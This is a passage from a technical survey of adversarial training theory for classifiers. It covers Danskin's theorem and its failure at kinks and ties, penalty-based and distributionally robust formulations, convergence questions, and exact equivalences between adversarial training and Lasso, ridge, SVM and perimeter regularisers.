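For the upper bound, let $\delta_t$ be a maximiser at the new weights. It was already allowed at the old ones, so $\varphi(\theta)\ge g(\theta,\delta_t)$ and

$$\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t} \;\le\; \frac{g(\theta+th,\delta_t)-g(\theta,\delta_t)}{t}$$

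By the mean value theorem, the right-hand side equals $h^\top\nabla_\theta g$ evaluated at $\delta_t$ and at some weights between $\theta$ and $\theta+th$. Because $S$ is compact, the points $\delta_t$ have at least one limit point as $t$ tends to 0, and by continuity, every limit point is a maximiser at $\theta$. The only maximiser is $\delta^*$, so $\delta_t$ tends to $\delta^*$ and the upper bound tends to the same value as the lower bound.

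With several maximisers, the lower bound holds for each of them, so the slope is the largest that any of them gives.

### Kinks and imperfect searches

Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The derivative of a ReLU jumps at zero, so the loss does not have the continuous gradient that Danskin's theorem requires. Max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values, cause the same problem. Mądry and colleagues argue that the jumps occupy a set of measure zero, so training will never encounter one.

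A search for a maximum can lead straight to a kink, which random perturbations would almost never hit. For example, two ReLUs can compute $g(\theta,\delta)=-|\theta-\delta|$, which has a kink at $\delta=\theta$. As long as the budget allows $\delta=\theta$, the maximum $\varphi(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ is at the kink and equals zero whatever the weight $\theta$, so the correct gradient of $\varphi$ is zero. A search that stops just short of the kink gives a gradient of $+1$ or $-1$, however close it gets.

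*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for functions with kinks. This version still needs at least one exact maximiser, and according to the paper, a suboptimal point can yield a zero gradient and stop training. For example, the loss $\max(0,\theta\delta)$, with $\theta=1$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, is largest at $\delta=1$, where the weight gradient is 1. But the loss is flat for negative $\delta$, so a search that starts there never moves and returns a weight gradient of zero.

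PGD finds local maxima of unknown quality, so this condition fails in practice too. Mądry and colleagues respond by shrinking the set $S$ until the local maximum is the global one. Danskin's theorem then applies to the smaller set, and a step against the gradient reduces the loss at the adversarial example PGD found. This is a much weaker result, because the smaller set can differ at every update and the loss elsewhere in the budget may rise.

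They also point out that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. A falling loss is necessary for success, but it is weak evidence of robustness to perturbations the search misses. For example, their wide CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of images perturbed by seven-step PGD.

### When two perturbations are equally bad

Even if the search finds an exact maximiser, following the negative gradient there may not lower $\varphi$ when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues claimed, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the negative gradient at any one maximiser lowers $\varphi$, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this corollary is false.

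The proof takes $h$ to be the gradient at one maximiser and shows that $\varphi$ rises in the direction $h$. It then wrongly concludes that $\varphi$ falls in the direction $-h$. This would follow if $\varphi$ were smooth, but at a kink $\varphi$ can rise in both directions. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, illustrates this with $\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\theta\delta=|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, but a step in either direction from zero raises $|\theta|$.

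In that example the weight is already at its best value, so no step could help. With two weights, the gradient can point the wrong way even though a good direction exists. Suppose perturbations A and B give the same, highest loss, with weight gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. For a small step, the change in each loss is minus the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the direction that the step goes against. With a learning rate of 0.1:

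| Step against | Loss at A | Loss at B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the gradient at A | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| (1, −2), the gradient at B | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| (1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A smaller learning rate shrinks all the numbers but changes none of the signs.

Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), computes several adversarial examples and the weight gradient at each. It uses the shortest weighted average of these gradients, where the averaging weights are non-negative and sum to one. In the example, the averages are $(1,\,4a-2)$ for $a$ between 0 and 1, and the shortest is $(1,0)$, at $a=1/2$. The shortest average $v$ has an inner product of at least $\|v\|^2$ with each gradient, so a small step against $v$ lowers all the tied losses. If $v$ is zero, no direction lowers them all. The guarantee covers only the maximisers the method has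 found, and each additional one requires another search and another weight gradient.

Randomly chosen weights almost never produce an exact tie with conflicting gradients. Danskin's theorem implies that $\varphi$ is locally Lipschitz, and such functions are differentiable almost everywhere. Wherever $\varphi$ is differentiable, all maximisers give the same weight gradient. This is because $\varphi(\theta)-g(\theta,\delta^*)$ is never negative, so it is at its minimum when it equals zero, and its gradient there is zero. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves a related result for image generators.

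But training minimises $\varphi$, whose low points often lie at kinks, as with $|\theta|$. Near-ties can also make a step raise the robust loss if the step is not tiny. In the example, a step against A's gradient does this unless A's loss started at least 0.3 above B's. Near-ties seem common in real networks. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* reports that searches from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found.

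A step that raises the robust loss can still be useful. After the step against A's gradient, B has the higher loss, so the next search should find B and the next step should go against $(1,-2)$. The sideways parts of the two steps cancel, leaving both losses 0.2 lower, the same as after two steps against $(1,0)$. The cancellation is less reliable in real training, because the loop visits each image once per epoch and the gradients change in between.

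The experiments give DDi limited support. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that on CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. PGD still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. Since most image classifiers have been of that kind, the practical case for DDi is weak. Cevher, who helped develop the method, told students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The objection shows that a proof is wrong, but nobody has shown that ties are what limits the robustness of ordinary networks.

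### A penalty in place of the budget

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, change the inner problem so that ties cannot occur. They let the perturbation be of any size but charge for the distance moved. With squared Euclidean distance, the penalised loss of one example is

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta) = \max_{\delta}\; \left\{ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \gamma\|\delta\|_2^2 \right\}$$

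The outer step is the same as before, because the penalty does not depend on the weights.

A large enough $\gamma$ makes the inner problem easy. Suppose the loss is smooth in the input and its second derivative is at most $\beta$ in every direction. The penalty term has second derivative $-2\gamma$ in every direction, so the sum has second derivative at most $\beta-2\gamma$. If $\gamma>\beta/2$, this bound is negative, so the sum is strongly concave. It then has exactly one peak, and gradient ascent with suitable steps converges to it at a geometric rate.

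For example, suppose the loss along one input direction is $1-\cos 2\delta$, whose second derivative is at most 4, and the adversary maximises this loss minus a penalty $\gamma\delta^2$. With $\gamma=1$ the maximum is reached at two points, $\delta\approx\pm0.95$, but with $\gamma=3$ it is reached only at $\delta=0$.

The example also shows the price of the guarantee, since a penalty large enough to remove the tie has removed the perturbation as well. When the input gradient is not zero, the perturbation survives but stays short. Strong concavity implies

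$$\|\delta^*\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2}{2\gamma-\beta}$$

Lowering $\gamma$ allows longer perturbations, but the proof that there is a single peak fails once $\gamma$ falls below $\beta/2$. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for large perturbations their method becomes a heuristic like the others. The guarantee doesn't hold for ReLU networks at any $\gamma$, because the slope of the loss can jump upwards at a kink and no finite $\gamma$ can offset that jump. Finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the ReLU's kink with a smooth curve.

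With a unique maximiser, Danskin's theorem gives the exact gradient. The maximiser also moves only gradually as the weights change, so the gradient of the penalised loss changes gradually too, and the standard analysis of SGD applies. Let $F$ be the penalised loss averaged over the data, $\lambda=2\gamma-\beta$, and $\tau$ the amount by which each search may fall short of the maximum. With a suitable constant learning rate, Sinha and colleagues prove that over $T$ updates

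$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{\lambda}\,\tau$$

Here $C$ depends on the starting loss, the noise in the gradients and the smoothness of the loss, and $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate is usual for SGD on non-convex losses. The term in $\tau$ does not shrink with more training, but it is small if the searches are accurate. Wang and colleagues had to assume strong concavity within the budget for their FOSC result, whereas here the penalty produces it. The theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small on average, not that the final network has a low robust loss.

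### Moving the whole distribution

The penalty also has a meaning in distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions close to the real one. Sinha and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. An adversary with a total limit of $\rho$ can use most of it on a few vulnerable images and leave the rest alone, which a fixed limit per image does not permit.

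Their duality result connects the two problems. For data distribution $Q$ and nearby distributions $P$,

$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi_\gamma]\right\}$$

So $\gamma$ penalises distance. Training with a fixed $\gamma$ does not set $\rho$ in advance. After training, the average squared distance between the original and perturbed examples measures how much robustness the network has achieved.

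For any $\gamma$, the expression in braces is an upper bound on the worst average loss. It also bounds the ordinary robust loss when each image can move a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{\rho}$, since such moves keep the average cost within $\rho$. If the program can solve the inner problem, this bound is a certificate, whereas PGD gives only a lower bound. The certificate covers the average loss, not the label of any particular image. Extending it from the training images to unseen data adds an error term that Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical use.

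The MNIST experiments used 15 ascent steps per weight update. At the chosen penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee did not cover all of them. All the trained networks had at least 99% clean accuracy. The penalised method matched or beat FGSM and PGD training against small perturbations but did worse against large ones.

### Does training converge?

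Training may not converge even with a correct gradient, because the size of the updates also matters. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a game in which the classifier and attacker take turns choosing their best response to each other's last move. They prove that play may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium where the classifier is robust.

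Alternating between finding the worst attack and fully retraining the classifier can cycle forever. For example, let the attacker set $\delta$ to maximise the product $\theta\delta$ and training set $\theta$ to minimise it, with both numbers between $-1$ and $1$. If $\theta=1$, the attacker chooses $\delta=1$. Retraining then moves $\theta$ to $-1$, the attacker switches to $\delta=-1$, and the cycle repeats without reaching the equilibrium at $\theta=\delta=0$. The usual training loop takes only a small step on the classifier before each new search, so this example does not show that ordinary adversarial training must cycle.

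Recent work still relies on strong assumptions. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026), which studies min-max training mainly for image generators, says that existing guarantees falter in deep learning because they require particular curvature or a particular separation between the two players' speeds. Simpler models allow more detailed analysis. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) extends an earlier result on logistic regression to the adversarial logistic loss of a linear model, and *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the exact dynamics of SGD.

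## When is adversarial training exactly the same as adding a regulariser?

In a linear model, the search for the worst perturbation can be replaced by a formula containing a norm of the weights, and common regularisers penalise the same norms. But adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss function, while a regulariser adds it outside, so the two methods are identical only if the norm can be moved outside. That depends on the shape of the loss and on which perturbations the budget allows.

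### The closed form for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with labels $y=\pm1$ has the margin $m=y\,w^\top x$, and a perturbation changes it by $y\,w^\top\delta$. By the same argument that gave the steepest step for each norm, the margin can fall by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, and some perturbation makes it fall by exactly that much. If the loss $\ell$ never increases as the margin grows, it is highest at the lowest margin, so

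$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big)=\ell\big(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

For maximum-norm perturbations, $\|w\|_*$ is $\|w\|_1$, and for Euclidean perturbations it is $\|w\|_2$. The earlier worked example had $w=(2,-1)$, a clean margin of 1 and a maximum-norm budget of 0.5. The formula gives $1-0.5\times3=-0.5$, the same margin that FGSM reached.

The formula also explains why the adversarial update shrank the weights. For the logistic loss and the maximum norm, let $m'=m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ be the worst-case margin. The weight gradient is

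$$-\sigma(-m')\,\big(y\,x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)$$

The first part, $y\,x$, fits the data, and the second part pulls every weight toward zero. In the example, $\sigma(0.5)=0.622$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The data part adds 0.062 to both weights. This makes one larger and the other smaller in absolute value, so the sum of absolute weights stays at 3, as it does in an ordinary update. The second part moves each weight 0.031 closer to zero, which reduces the sum to 2.938.

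### Why this is not weight decay

An $L_1$ penalty adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss and pulls every non-zero weight toward zero with constant strength $\lambda$. In adversarial logistic regression the strength is $\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m')$, where $m'$ is the example's worst-case margin. This is 99% of $\varepsilon$ at a margin of $-5$, half of $\varepsilon$ at zero, and 0.7% of $\varepsilon$ at 5. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference between the two methods. Once the model classifies an example with a wide enough margin, the pull from that example practically disappears, while the pull from the $L_1$ penalty stays the same. If the model underfits, the adversarial pull stays strong and makes the underfitting worse.

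The difference is greatest when some linear classifier keeps every worst-case margin positive. Doubling all its weights then doubles those margins and lowers every loss. Adversarial training therefore has no finite solution and the weights keep growing, whereas an $L_1$ penalty would stop them.

The penalty is also the more pessimistic of the two. The logistic loss never falls faster than the margin rises, so

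$$\ell(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\;\le\;\ell(m)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

In the worked example, the left side is 0.974 and the right side is $0.313+1.5=1.813$, so a penalty with $\lambda=\varepsilon$ overstates the damage an attacker can do. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the gap widens with more than two classes, because weight decay treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, but a single perturbation can rarely align with every class's weight vector. They expect a still larger gap in deep networks. Their MNIST networks trained well on adversarial examples with $\varepsilon=0.25$. When they instead used an $L_1$ penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients had no regularising benefit.

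Later experiments got better results from weight decay. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) revisited the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, which in Goodfellow and colleagues' version misclassified 99% of FGSM images. Strong weight decay reduced that error to 43% with an $L_1$ penalty and 64% with an $L_2$ penalty, which uses the squared Euclidean norm. The advantage of $L_1$ fits the formula, since FGSM limits the maximum norm of the perturbation. The clean error was about 4%, compared with 1.6% in the original experiment. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) trained a small convolutional network with two levels of $L_2$ weight decay, 0.0001 and 0.1. Fooling the network with more decay required larger perturbations, though the paper calls high weight decay "clearly not the panacea".

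### Which perturbations give the Lasso and ridge regression?

The norm can leave the loss without any error if the loss has a constant slope. Linear regression provides the simplest case. It predicts a number $y$ by $w^\top x$ and leaves a residual $r=y-w^\top x$. A perturbation can change the residual by any amount up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in either direction, so the largest absolute residual is $|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If the loss is the absolute residual, adversarial training minimises

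$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

and is exactly the same as adding a norm penalty of strength $\varepsilon$.

Most regression uses squared residuals. Its two best-known regularised forms are ridge regression, which penalises $\|w\|_2^2$, and the Lasso, which penalises $\|w\|_1$ and sets many weights to exactly zero. Both correspond to worst-case problems in which the attacker does not have a separate budget for each example.

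Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, put the $N$ examples in the rows of a matrix $X$, so that each column holds the values of one feature across the whole dataset. Their attacker may change every column by a vector $\Delta_j$ of Euclidean length at most $c$, and the loss is the length of the residual vector $r=y-Xw$. The triangle inequality gives

$$\Big\|r-\sum_j w_j\Delta_j\Big\|_2\;\le\;\|r\|_2+c\sum_j|w_j|$$

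The two sides are equal if every column moves along the residual vector, with $\Delta_j=-c\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,r/\|r\|_2$. The resulting changes to the residual all point in the same direction, so the worst case is $\|r\|_2+c\|w\|_1$, the residual length plus an $L_1$ penalty.

Statisticians call this problem the square-root Lasso, because it uses $\|r\|_2$ where the ordinary Lasso uses $\|r\|_2^2$. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, treats the step from one to the other as a separate theorem. Comparing derivatives shows that a solution with residual $r\neq0$ also minimises $\|r\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$ if $\lambda=2c\|r\|_2$. The two methods therefore produce the same range of solutions, but the $\lambda$ that matches a given $c$ depends on the data and is unknown until the problem is solved.

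The attack also explains why the Lasso sets weights to zero. Let $r_{-j}$ be the residual vector when the model uses only the features other than $j$. At the solution, $w_j$ is zero if the inner product of column $j$ with $r_{-j}$ is smaller in absolute value than $c\|r_{-j}\|_2$, which is the most an attacker can change that inner product by altering column $j$ within the budget. The Lasso therefore gives no weight to a feature if the attacker could cancel or reverse its inner product with $r_{-j}$.

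Xu and colleagues obtain other regularisers by changing the set of perturbations. If a single budget $c$ limits the Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the worst case is $\|r\|_2+c\|w\|_2$, a square-root form of ridge regression. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents ridge regression, the Lasso and support vector machines as robust optimisation problems.

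### One budget for the whole dataset

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, together with a norm penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor found its perturbation set in a second paper, *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). Their attacker has a single budget $c$ for the whole dataset, $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$, and may divide it among the examples in any way. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, the worst total loss is

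$$\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\,1-m_i)+c\,\|w\|_*$$

The proof depends on how the attacker can best divide the budget among the examples. Since the classes are not separable, every classifier gets at least one example wrong. The hinge loss on that example already has slope one, so using the whole budget there raises the total loss by $c\|w\|_*$. No other division can raise it more, because the slope is never more than one.

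If a model with $\|w\|_*=1$ has margins of 3, 0.5 and $-1$ on three examples, its hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 2, a total of 2.5. An attacker with a shared budget of 0.6 can raise the total to 3.1, which matches the formula. If the attacker can move each example by 0.6, as in adversarial training, the second and third losses rise by 0.6 each, the first stays at zero, and the total is 3.7. The extra loss is now $0.6\|w\|_*$ times the number of examples whose loss rises. That number changes with the weights, so no fixed coefficient on $\|w\|_*$ can reproduce the extra loss.

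The equivalence holds only when the data are not separable. If the margins were 3, 2 and 2, a shared budget of 0.6 would leave every hinge loss at zero, but the formula would still add 0.6, so the penalised loss would only be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This matters for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which maps the inputs to a space where the classes are always separable.

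Xu and colleagues consider per-example budgets too conservative, because an attacker who can move each of the $N$ examples by $c$ has up to $N$ times the total budget. They cite an earlier finding that, when the disturbance is neutral noise, a norm-regularised classifier often outperforms one that is robust to per-example changes. Their argument is weaker when an attacker deliberately alters each input at test time, because moving one image does not reduce the budget for the next.

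They also use the shared budget to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and pair training examples with nearby test examples of the same label. As the dataset grows, the share of examples that can be paired within any fixed distance tends to one. The penalised training loss bounds the loss on the paired test examples, so only the few unpaired ones fall outside the bound.

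The equivalences so far, with $r_i$ for a residual and $m_i$ for a margin, are these:

| Allowed perturbation | Loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each example, size at most ε | Any non-increasing function ℓ of the margin | Sum of ℓ(mᵢ − ε‖w‖∗) |
| Each example, size at most ε | Absolute residual | Sum of \|rᵢ\| + Nε‖w‖∗ |
| Each example, size at most ε | Squared residual | Sum of (\|rᵢ\| + ε‖w‖∗)² |
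| Each feature column, Euclidean length at most c | Length of residual vector | ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁ |
| Whole data matrix, Frobenius norm at most c | Length of residual vector | ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₂ |
| All examples together, total size at most c | Hinge, non-separable classes | Sum of hinge losses + c‖w‖∗ |

### Adversarial training for least squares

The squared residual with a separate budget for each example is the case that Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied. Expanding the square shows how it differs from the usual regularisers:

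$$\frac1N\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2=\frac1N\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1N\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

The middle term is a norm penalty whose strength is proportional to the average absolute residual, so it weakens as the model fits the training data better, much as the penalty's effect in logistic regression fades when the margin is wide. The last term does not weaken, because an attacker can still create an error of $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ on an example that the model fits perfectly.

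For maximum-norm perturbations, the result is close to the square-root Lasso, and it would be identical if all the residuals had the same absolute value. When the residuals differ, an attacker who is limited only by the length of the change to each column can concentrate on the examples that the model already fits badly. For example, let $w=(2,-1)$ and let two examples have residuals of 0 and 5. An attacker who may change each column by a length of 0.5 puts the whole change into the second example and raises the length of the residual vector from 5 to 6.5. If the same column limit is instead spread evenly over the two examples, each entry can change by at most 0.354, so the residuals become 1.06 and 6.06, and their length is 6.15.

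Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training exactly matches the Lasso or ridge regression when the target values are non-negative, every feature has mean zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. All the residuals are then non-negative, so their average absolute value equals their average. Since the features have mean zero, that average is the mean target $\bar y$, whatever the weights. The penalty becomes $2\varepsilon\bar y\|w\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, which depends on the weights only through their norm. Maximum-norm training therefore gives a Lasso solution for some $\lambda$, and Euclidean training gives a ridge solution, though no simple formula converts $\varepsilon$ into $\lambda$.

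The match is approximate under looser conditions, such as features distributed symmetrically around zero. Ribeiro and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$ on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, and plotted how the weights changed. The curves for maximum-norm adversarial training and the Lasso were almost indistinguishable.

**When it fits the data perfectly.** The methods differ more when the model has more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training selects the one with the smallest dual norm for every budget from just above zero up to a threshold

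$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|}$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the vector that maximises $\alpha^\top y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1$. Ridge regression, by contrast, reaches its smallest-norm exact fit only in the limit as $\lambda$ tends to zero.

A single training example shows where the threshold comes from. Let $y=1$ and $\|x\|_2=1$, and write the weights as $w=ax$ for a scalar $a$. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ minimises the square of $|1-a|+\varepsilon|a|$. Between $a=0$ and $a=1$, this expression is linear with slope $\varepsilon-1$. The minimum is therefore at $a=1$, a perfect fit, when $\varepsilon<1$, and it jumps to $a=0$ when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1. Ridge regression instead minimises $(1-a)^2+\lambda a^2$, and its solution $a=1/(1+\lambda)$ changes smoothly with $\lambda>0$ and never reaches 0 or 1. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same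 sudden change under adversarial training in simulations with 60 training examples and 200 features.

So a larger budget does not change the trained model below the threshold. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where the numerator uses the same norm as the perturbations, the solution is exactly zero. A model with zero weights makes the same prediction for every input, as did the small MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues could not train on PGD examples.

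The smallest-norm fit is robust to attacks measured in the norm used for training, but not necessarily to attacks measured in another. A model trained with the Euclidean norm has a small $\|w\|_2$, but the damage from a maximum-norm attack is proportional to $\|w\|_1$. With $p$ features, $\|w\|_1$ can be up to $\sqrt p$ times as large as $\|w\|_2$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that limit is about 55.

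**Setting the budget.** The budget in adversarial training is easier to set than the Lasso's $\lambda$. In the standard theory of the Lasso, $\lambda$ should be proportional to the size of the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable error bound for maximum-norm adversarial training with a budget that does not depend on the noise level. The expansion above suggests why, since the middle term gets stronger as the residuals grow, and larger noise makes larger residuals. In an experiment that predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes, adversarial training with a budget chosen by this theory did about as well as a Lasso whose $\lambda$ was chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

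### Stochastic gradient descent as ridge regression with a changing penalty

These results describe the solution but not how training reaches it. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Fabrizzio Sabelli, July 2026) describes the path training takes for Euclidean perturbations and least squares. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $K$, and the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. SGD draws a fresh example at every update, and the analysis becomes exact as the number of input dimensions grows.

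With Gaussian data, the average absolute residual is always $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times the root-mean-square residual. The middle term of the expansion therefore depends on only two numbers, the size of the weights and the size of the typical error. Let $R(w)$ be half the mean squared error on clean data and let $q=\|w\|_2/\sqrt{2R(w)}$ be the ratio of the two sizes. The average adversarial update then has the same form as a ridge update, $-\gamma_{\text{eff}}\,(\nabla R(w)+\lambda_{\text{eff}}\,w)$. If $\gamma$ is the actual learning rate,

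$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}=\gamma\,(1+0.80\,\varepsilon q),\qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+0.80\,\varepsilon/q}{1+0.80\,\varepsilon q}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ the two quantities change as follows:

| Ratio q of weight size to error | Effective learning rate | Effective ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 γ | 4.08 |
| 1 | 1.40 γ | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.99 γ | 0.058 |

While the weights are small and the errors large, adversarial training behaves like heavily penalised regression at the ordinary learning rate. As the fit improves, the penalty falls and the effective learning rate rises.

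With these two schedules, adversarial training and ridge regression have the same average update, but the random part of the SGD update differs slightly. Over a fixed stretch of training, Sabelli bounds the difference between their errors, and between their squared weight norms, by a constant times $\varepsilon^2(1/2-1/\pi)\approx0.18\,\varepsilon^2$. The constant doesn't grow with the dimension, provided that the error and the weights stay within fixed bounds and away from zero. If $q$ converges, the weights approach a ridge solution with the final value of $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$. This solution barely shrinks the weights in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and shrinks them almost to zero in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

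Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the weights with the lowest robust loss. In ordinary least squares without noise, every example has zero loss at the best weights, so the random part of the updates disappears as training approaches them, and any constant rate below a certain threshold works. Adversarial examples still have a positive loss at the best weights, so individual updates keep pushing the weights away even though the pushes cancel on average. The largest learning rate that still brings the weights closer therefore shrinks to zero as they approach the optimum. The analysis concerns a linear model on idealised data, so we can't use it to determine how quickly the learning rate of a deep network should fall.

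### A penalty on the length of the decision boundary

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) gives one exact equivalence. The classifier can be any function, linear or not, that assigns one of two labels to each input, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

Let the labels be 0 and 1 and let $u(x)$ be the classifier's answer. For an example with label 0, the worst-case loss is the largest value of $u$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, which equals the clean loss $u(x)$ plus the difference $\max u-u(x)$. For an example with label 1, the worst-case loss is the clean loss $1-u(x)$ plus the difference $u(x)-\min u$. In both cases the difference is 1 if the classifier is right about the example but the decision boundary lies within reach, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the data gives

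$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{share of correct examples within }\varepsilon\text{ of the boundary}$$

These vulnerable examples fill a thin strip along the boundary, and the share of the data in the strip is roughly its width times the length of the boundary times the density of the data. Dividing this share by $\varepsilon$ gives a measure of the boundary's length, weighted towards places where data are dense. Bungert and colleagues call it a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on the boundary's surroundings as well as the boundary itself. Adversarial training is the same as minimising the clean error plus $\varepsilon$ times this perimeter.

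Suppose the data fill a unit square at uniform density and a straight vertical line separates the classes. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the strip within $\varepsilon$ of the line is 0.02 wide, so a classifier that follows the line has a clean error of zero and a robust error of 2%. If the true boundary instead winds back and forth with a length of 3, a classifier that follows it exactly has a robust error of about 6%. A straighter boundary that misclassifies 2% of the data may then have a lower robust error, so adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

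As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the strip measure approaches an ordinary boundary length weighted by the density of the data. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) makes this precise using a notion of convergence designed for minimisation problems. The equivalence also has a convex version, in which $u$ may take any value between 0 and 1. Its solutions yield optimal classifiers, and Bungert and colleagues use this version to prove that optimal classifiers exist and that some of them have regular boundaries. Most of their results hold for any measure of distance between inputs.

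The equivalence is exact, but it saves no computation for deep networks, because finding which examples lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary takes the same search as finding adversarial examples. In a linear model, the distance from any input to the boundary can be calculated directly using the norm of the weights, but a deep network has no such formula.

Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, express the penalty through random walks. Each random way of moving a point within the budget gives an average value of $u$, and the largest of these averages equals the largest value of $u$ near the point. Replacing each maximum with such an average also lets them describe the penalty's subgradients, which take the place of gradients where a function has kinks. Image-denoising programs rewrite ordinary boundary length in a similar way to get algorithms that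 provably converge, and Bungert and Schmitt suggest that the same approach could apply to adversarial training. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not train a classifier.

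## Can a penalty on the input gradient replace the adversarial step in a deep network?

There is no formula for a deep network's worst-case loss, but over a short enough distance the loss is almost linear in the input. This suggests replacing the search for the worst-case input with a penalty on the size of the input gradient at the clean image, much as a norm penalty replaces the search in some linear models. At very small perturbation budgets, the two methods give almost the same results. Gradient penalties did poorly for years at the budgets researchers usually test, but in a 2024 experiment on ImageNet, one came within five percentage points of adversarial training.

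### The first-order penalty

Let $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ be the input gradient at the clean image. The steepest step raises a linear loss by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient, so to a first approximation

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*$$

The penalty is therefore $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ for maximum-norm perturbations and $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ for Euclidean ones. In a deep network $g$ points in a different direction for every image, so training has to compute the penalty separately for each image.

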